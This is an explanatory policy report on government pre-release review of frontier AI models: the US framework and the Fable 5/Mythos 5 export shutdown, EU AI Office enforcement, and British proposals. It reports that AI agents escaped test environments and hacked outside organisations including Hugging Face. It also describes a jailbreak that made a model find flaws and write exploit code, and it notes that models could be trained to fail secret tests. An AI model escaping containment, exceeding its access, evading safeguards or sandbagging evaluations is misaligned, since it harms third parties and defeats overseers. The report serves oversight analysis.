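Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had reportedly told the president that companies feared a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

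The draft, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, is almost identical to the order Trump signed twelve days later. It already gave the determination to the NSA director and ruled out mandatory licensing. The main change to section 3 cut the period of early access from 90 days to 30. The draft also required officials to consult the director of NIST directly, whereas the final order names the commerce secretary, acting through that director. So if fear of licensing stopped the May signing, the final text offered the companies little new reassurance beyond a shorter wait.

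The shorter wait matters to companies that release models every few months. If Anthropic had given the government a full 90 days with Mythos 5.2 before release, access would have had to start three weeks before Mythos 5.1 launched. Thirty days is less disruptive, but it might allow only one thorough round of testing, with little time to fix a weakness and retest.

A source told Axios in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the draft also left unclear whether a company sharing a model with the US government could share it with allies who wanted to run their own tests. The final order did not answer this question. The White House addressed it in September, when it asked for American agencies to test new models before AISI did.

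### What is known about the August framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies among those present. The public has not seen the framework, so what follows comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

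According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "State-of-the-art" is an odd way to identify danger because it compares a model with its rivals. A model that can break into a hospital's network may be state of the art in August and ordinary by December, but the hospital is no safer unless its defences have improved. The NSA's classified threshold may be more stable, but no public account explains how it fits with these terms.

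During the 30 days, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that earlier proposals overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. The limits would partly address this gap, but only for those 30 days and only if the company takes part.

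Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions of their models close to the ones they planned to release. This reduces the risk of testing an outdated version, but it leaves companies less time to fix any problems the testers find. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. If they missed a danger, it might be hard to establish who was responsible, even though the NSA director would make the designation.

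The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding such models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The exclusion currently covers the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that Nolan says worry Washington most. Including them might not achieve much, since a Chinese company would have little reason to volunteer. Some developers of open-weight models worry that customers will prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved". The framework offers no such approval, but buyers may assume that it does, as they may with AISI's tests.

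### The lawsuit over the documents

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

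Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on October 30 the government refused to release anything more. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and said it could not safely separate out any part for release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

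| Records withheld | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged advice or deliberations |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice or deliberations |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

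The first message on this list to a company about trusted partners is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were already clearing customers for early access while the rules were unfinished. The government says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, which suggests that companies propose customers and officials decide which to clear.

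Allen argues that the government set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". That claim goes too far for a voluntary offer, because a president doesn't need a new law to ask companies for help. The objection would be stronger if officials used the framework to stop a company from releasing a model.

The legal dispute is partly about what the order classifies. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that only the benchmarking is classified, and that the government's statements and its decision to share the framework with companies suggest the rest is not. Sharing it with companies is weak evidence, since the government can show classified documents to contractors with security clearance. The better evidence is an official's remark to Axios in August that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast"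 something to everyone. By October, the government was saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework in between, or the August remark may have been careless, but the government has not publicly explained the change.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by November 6, and no later release of the framework has come to light.

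### A line that companies and Congress cannot see

De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will want to review it. The order offers a partial substitute: companies can ask about a model in development, and officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". This works best for companies that officials already talk to. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the August briefing might have to decide whether to take part without having seen the terms.

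A designation carries no legal duty, so a company that fails to predict one will not be fined. But a company that wants to cooperate still has to plan its launch around a review of up to a month, followed by a period of unknown length with trusted partners. Because the threshold is secret, the company can only guess whether its model will be designated. If it knew that the threshold was, for example, taking over a defended network in half of all attempts, it could run a similar test itself and tell the government early.

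Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that a classified benchmark, combined with a role in choosing trusted partners, lets officials favour some companies over others. A bank with early access can find security flaws in its software before criminals get the same model, while a rival bank has to wait. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have been approved and that the government has published no criteria for joining them. Frazier and Rozenshtein nevertheless supported the May draft, because they thought the danger from models that can hack justified the drawbacks and that the alternative was informal pressure with no settled rules.

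Members of Congress can receive classified information, but the order does not require anyone to give it to them. In July the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model. It warned that the system might miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. Legislators would need to see the criteria and the record of reviews to know whether any of this had happened. State legislators have even less access. Protect Democracy told the court that California legislators were working on AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

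According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But moving the decision to a civilian agency would not be enough to ensure public scrutiny. CAISI is civilian, and days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments.

### Publishing the rule and keeping the tests secret

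Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the tests. A company that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them, or to pass them if it wanted the prestige of a designation, and detailed results could show criminals which attacks work. But governments regularly publish rules and then amend them, so the possibility that the framework may change is a poor reason to hide it.

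The government can fairly withhold the names of trusted partners because customer lists are confidential, but that is not a reason to withhold the criteria for choosing them.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". De Mooy's more detailed proposal borrows from export controls. For decades, American rules publicly stated the encryption key length or computer speed at which a company needed permission to export a product, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that make a model count as covered, the standard of evidence and the steps the NSA director follows.

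The comparison with encryption is useful but imperfect, because a company knows the length of an encryption key from its own design but can learn how well a model hacks only by testing it, and the result depends on the test. De Mooy suggests adding a public screen based on computing power, which developers can calculate before training. One such threshold is 10²⁶ operations. She acknowledges that computing power is a poor measure of risk, since better methods and further training can make a model more dangerous without taking it past the limit. With a screen, companies would know when to expect the government to contact them, but it could not replace the NSA's judgment.

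The government could publish much of what decides borderline cases without revealing any tests. It could state whether it is concerned about novices or hostile states, how well defended the target network is, and whether an uncertain result counts for or against designation. Companies could then build practice networks to match, while the NSA kept its own networks secret. A company that disagreed with a designation would at least know what it had to disprove.

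De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of a few stated outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a limited delay, with written reasons and a right of appeal for the company. If the 30 days passed without a decision, the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific law to stop it. That default would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would put the burden of proof on the testers, who might have had too little time to find a rare but serious danger.

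Her proposal for annual statistics would be easier to adopt. The government would report how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress could then see whether companies were taking part and whether the reviews ever changed a release, and an attacker would learn almost nothing.

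## US release restrictions imposed in June 2026

The Commerce Department required a licence for two Anthropic models ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed mandatory licensing. The disclaimer did not prevent this because the department relied on export law instead of the order.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software.

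Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. According to the Washington Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

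After the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too.

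Amazon may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

At about 1 p.m. on Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, the White House adviser, later said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details. Both accounts may be partly true, because Anthropic could have declined to withdraw the models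 that afternoon but been willing to fix them.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence to export either model or to provide it to a foreign national anywhere, including inside the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

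Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. This is compatible with Reuters' account, because Lutnick could have named the people he was worried about without explaining what Amazon had found or why it would help them.

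Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone. The shutdown also affected parts of the government. Defense One (2026) reported that some NSA analysts were about to lose access to Mythos.

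Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. It is doubtful that the power covers an AI model that people use over the internet. A customer in Paris who sends Fable 5 a question gets text back, while the model stays on its server. Export control specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not control such remote access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The restrictions may also raise free speech problems, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

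### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued the government on June 23 and asked a federal court to cancel the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It told the court that losing the models was threatening its business.

According to Rasser, Legion made two main arguments. The first was that no statute gave the department this power, and that the law on economic emergencies specifically excludes informational materials. The second relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against the administration's emergency tariffs gave Legion a recent precedent.

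Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published on July 31 by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The lawsuit therefore did not settle whether the department had the power it used. Another company could raise the same arguments, but only if the government restricted another model and the restriction lasted long enough for a court to rule.

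### What returned, and when

The legal restriction ended on June 30 and the public regained access on July 1, so accounts differ on when the models came back. Anthropic gives the dates for each model.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| June 12 | Switched off for everyone | Switched off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Government approves access for some US organisations |
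| June 30 | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| July 1 | Available again worldwide | Available to the approved US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter on June 30 that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Anthropic said that day that it was still coordinating with the government to give Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners.

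### Whether government testers checked Amazon's finding

No published account shows that CAISI, the NSA or any other government tester reproduced Amazon's jailbreak before Lutnick sent his letter. There is better evidence that CAISI took part before the launch and before the restoration, but most of it comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AISI were among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while another told Axios only that officials had known about it and had not objected. CAISI is the most likely American tester, since it had an agreement with Anthropic, but neither source named an agency.

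The best evidence about the order comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. He testified at a hearing that the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) scheduled for July 14. S&P Global (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about Jassy's warning. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, saying that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said it was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

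Kessler's answer suggests that CAISI contributed, but he did not say so. He explained which office assesses models, but not whether that office had assessed Amazon's finding or what it had concluded. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the rules for this type of letter did not require them to.

Officials may have relied on earlier tests of the underlying model. If CAISI or the NSA had already measured how well Mythos 5 could hack, the government only needed to know how much of that ability the jailbreak unlocked, which officials and Anthropic disagreed about.

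About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, which was enough time for a rough check. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic said it had already reviewed the report it believed was behind the order and confirmed that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. CAISI could have made a similar comparison just as quickly if it had the report. It would have taken longer to find out whether someone could extend Amazon's technique to more dangerous tasks.

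Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kinds of questions network defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Her opinion was informed and came from outside Anthropic, but Anthropic had chosen whom to ask.

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said on June 30 that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards, so CAISI had tested the new ones by the day the controls ended. Its work probably helped to end the restrictions, though Anthropic did not say that Lutnick had waited for the results.

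According to Anthropic, CAISI considered even the old safeguards "extraordinarily strong", although a weakness in them had led the department to act. If Anthropic reported this correctly, CAISI's opinion is awkward for the government. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have one dangerous gap.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

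On June 26, the day the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had asked it to start with a limited release, and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes all three statements.

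OpenAI described a request. Telling officials who the partners were does not prove that officials chose them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) calls the partners "vetted" but does not make clear who vetted them.

The evidence of government approval is stronger for Anthropic. Officials had approved the list of 111 organisations before the June order, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut off a telecoms company at the government's request. The June 26 decision determined which organisations could use Mythos 5 again. The government's withheld messages about trusted partners begin on June 25 and may record these decisions.

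### The claim that this is a licensing system

In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) used the same description in October. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, wrote that the export controls had "turned voluntary review into required oversight".

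The administration's answer is that the order makes review voluntary. Sacks said the administration had imposed the export controls reluctantly, and senior officials told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of trying to get Anthropic to cooperate. On this view, the government dealt with one dangerous product, and other companies can still decline a review.

A company can lawfully refuse a voluntary review, but it has good reason to worry about what will happen if it does. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler testified that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the route in the order. An official had also told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

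Conner is therefore right about the pressure on companies. "Licensing" describes the procedure less accurately, because a licensing system normally has an application, published criteria and a way to appeal. OpenAI had no published standard to meet before the broad launch of GPT-5.6. In that respect it was worse off than a drug company, which knows what the FDA will judge.

The pressure may also give testers more access than their agreements do. On June 30 Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with help from its staff and a large amount of computing power. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had warned that the shutdown might make AI companies less open with the government. Both could happen if companies hand over their models but become more careful about what they put in writing.

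### Acting without a public finding

Lutnick took two models off the market without needing a verdict from CAISI. A government whose testers only advise can therefore still decide that a model is too dangerous, but its ministers may make that decision without any public finding to support it.

That left outsiders unable to judge the government's reasons. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. A published test could have shown whether the technical case alone was strong enough to explain the order, though it could not have proved what officials were thinking.

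AI companies also need to know what standard they must meet. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no company can currently build these, so a government that applied that standard consistently would have to restrict every capable model.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would get a low score for added ability if Anthropic is right about the weaker models. It might score higher for ease of discovery, because Anthropic says it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which many programmers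 might try. The draft does not include a score that would justify government action, and the companies writing it have an interest in setting that score high.

Supporters of executive discretion can argue that an urgent threat leaves no time for any of this. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and a working jailbreak can spread within hours. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were also worried about access from China, where a group might copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which no later order could undo. The government might also have had intelligence it could not reveal, although Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access with the company.

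This is a good argument for letting a minister act before testers have finished. Even critics of the June order accept some version of it. Conner thinks Congress may need to give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

But urgency doesn't explain why the government published no technical finding, either during the 18 days of restrictions or when it lifted them. By then Anthropic had blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, so describing the technique would have carried less risk. Urgency is also a weaker justification for the GPT-5.6 request, because that model was not yet public and officials could have asked for a short delay while CAISI tested it and published a summary.

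In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* of August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators accepted that the government must be able to act quickly when a risk is real. They asked which agencies evaluate models and which make the decisions, naming CAISI and the NSA among others. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how a company can submit evidence or appeal.

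Giving CAISI the power to issue verdicts might not have stopped the June order. If Lutnick had kept his export powers, he could have acted before CAISI reported, or he could have overruled its finding, as the FDA's commissioner overruled the scientists on aspartame. But a requirement to publish CAISI's finding within a few weeks would have given Anthropic, Congress and the court hearing Legion's case something specific to challenge.

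## The European AI Office, which can both test and enforce

The US government used an export law to take two AI models off the market in June 2026. The European Union has a law made for AI, the 2024 AI Act, which sets out steps officials must follow before they can do something similar. The Act puts the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of enforcing its rules on general-purpose AI models. The AI Office, part of the Commission, does most of this work.

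The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand information from a developer, test the developer's model, require changes that reduce the risks, and have the model restricted or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

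The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

That figure determines which developers have these duties, not which models are too dangerous to sell. The Act has no capability line like the one in OpenAI's policy. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and under it each company defines its own levels of risk and explains which it will accept. The AI Office can make binding judgments, but it mainly judges whether a company has managed its risks properly, and companies still set many of the rules.

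### From an alert to a fine

A full case would go through the steps below, though the Commission can begin without an alert.

| Step | Condition | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A panel of scientists suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU | It has no new duties yet, because an alert does not bind the Commission |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check compliance | It must answer, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine |
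| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or officials want to investigate a systemic risk | It must give access, but can object to the outside experts |
| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission considers them necessary | It can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules or refused an earlier demand, deliberately or through negligence | It can see the evidence, reply and go to court |

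The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of the AI Office's power to evaluate models, requires the Office to consult a board of member states before it tests a model. A request for access must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Before requesting access, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own tests and safeguards.

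*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code and everything that the company's own employees can use. They can also make the company stop logging what the officials do, so that it cannot learn their tests. The company must remove any technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. These powers would make it harder for a company to give testers only minimal help.

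Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not expressly attach that condition to restricting or recalling a model, but the Commission would probably want test results anyway, because a court would ask why a recall was necessary.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding (one that looks justified at first sight) that the company broke the Act. An alarming test result would not be enough if the company had followed the rules.

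The Act's own articles on enforcement against general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, do not mention interim orders. A company could therefore challenge the power to issue them, arguing that the Commission could not create it in a regulation about procedure. But the Commission would at least have to give reasons for such an order.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. A few of its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full versions if they promise to keep them confidential. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For other measures, the Act borrows from the EU's general rules on checking products,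 which normally give a company at least ten working days to be heard.

### Where testing stays separate from judging

The same institution can test a model, find its developer at fault and set the fine. The 1983 American committee on chemical risks preferred a similar arrangement, with assessors kept inside the regulator. But the Act gives outsiders a role at several points.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether the experts share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule them out. Banning everyone with a recent contract would exclude some of the most experienced testers, because testers often learn how to examine frontier models by working with the companies that make them.

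A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office alerts about dangerous models. The Commission appointed its members in June, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but it must give good reasons. Like the FDA's advisory committees, it cannot make the regulator act. No formal alert from the panel is publicly known, so it is unclear how the Commission would respond to one.

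These arrangements do less to address a conflict of interest within the AI Office, which also promotes European AI. For example, it has invited European companies to present their products to a network of innovation centres. It could be tempted to treat a European developer more gently than an American one, much as the US Commerce Department could favour American companies. Outside experts and judges can make such favouritism harder to hide once there is a case, but the Commission chooses which cases to open.

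### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send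 a second request, and ignoring it can lead to a fine.

Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On October 9 the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control.

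The Commission had sent the two companies further questions by late November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6 the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, and no evaluation of either company's models under Article 92 was publicly known.

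The pace has drawn criticism. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Three civil society groups, joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, asked EU leaders to be ready to use every power in the Act, up to removing models from the market.

Giving companies a fair hearing takes time, and officials would be unwise to fine a company before reading its answers. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 between the first requests and Bloomberg's report. Officials can use a procedure this slow to punish a company for past carelessness, but not to decide whether a particular model should be released.

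### Whether the research exemption covers escaped agents

The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission cannot punish OpenAI or Anthropic for what their models did during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test as the law's first serious enforcement test.

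Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for AI agents that go out of control, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The best support for her view is Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have very little effect if everything a company did during that stage were exempt.

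The companies could answer that the exemption limits the whole Act, including Article 55, so the duty begins when a model goes on the market and covers only later work on it. This is a reasonable reading of the exemption, but it would have the odd result that a company must guard against its model attacking other people's computers after launch, while the same attack a week earlier would fall outside the Act.

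The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This exception fits these incidents badly, even where an agent broke into a real company, because OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their tests contained.

The answer may depend on facts the Commission is still collecting. A company would find it harder to claim an exemption for work before release if it was testing a model it already sold in Europe. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under that theory, officials could focus on the company's precautions instead of the hack itself. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, though it may have done so out of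 caution.

The dispute affects more than these two cases because, if the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers are weakest before a model's release, when AISI does its most useful work. Other laws, including those against computer crime, could still apply to the companies, but they would not give the AI Office access to a model for testing.

### Access and staff compared with AISI

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has more than twice as many technical experts, although it has no rules to enforce. The Office's safety unit is closer in size to CAISI, but this comparison may overstate the Office's capacity for testing, because an enforcement unit also needs staff to write legal decisions and answer companies' objections.

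The Office can draw on the scientific panel and hire independent experts, but it is still working out how to use outside testers. It has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside testers need, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to another workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September New York Times report that found staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the Act.

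The Office has a much stronger legal right to access models than AISI. AISI could do nothing when Anthropic left it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, whereas a company that refuses a valid request from the Commission can face a large fine. But AISI has published detailed tests of several frontier models, some with their safeguards switched off, while the Commission's known dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic since August consist of questions and answers. Before the Commission's powers began, Europe also relied on companies' permission, as when Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model.

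This is weak evidence against legal powers, because the Office had held them for only four months by December. But it does show that a right to demand a model doesn't provide the people or methods to test it. The civil society groups made a similar point when they asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

The Office's right of access may also not cover some of the most important models. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, and Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission would probably have struggled to demand it directly. But if Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1, the public version, in Europe, officials could have asked for its weights and studied the same underlying model without Fable's safeguards, though only after launch.

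A request for an American model's weights could also bring the Commission into conflict with the US government. If the Commission had held its powers during the June restrictions and demanded Fable 5's weights, Anthropic would have needed an American export licence to obey European law.

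## British proposals for a regulator beside the AI Security Institute

Britain has no law like the EU's AI Act, and AISI has none of the European AI Office's powers. Campaigners, researchers and two parliamentary committees want to change this. They disagree about whether AISI should become a regulator or remain a tester while another body makes the decisions.

### The promise of a statutory footing

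In January 2025 the British government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, so that an Act of Parliament would establish the institute and define its job. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the aim was to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with AI developers, so companies could still have refused it access. The government also promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

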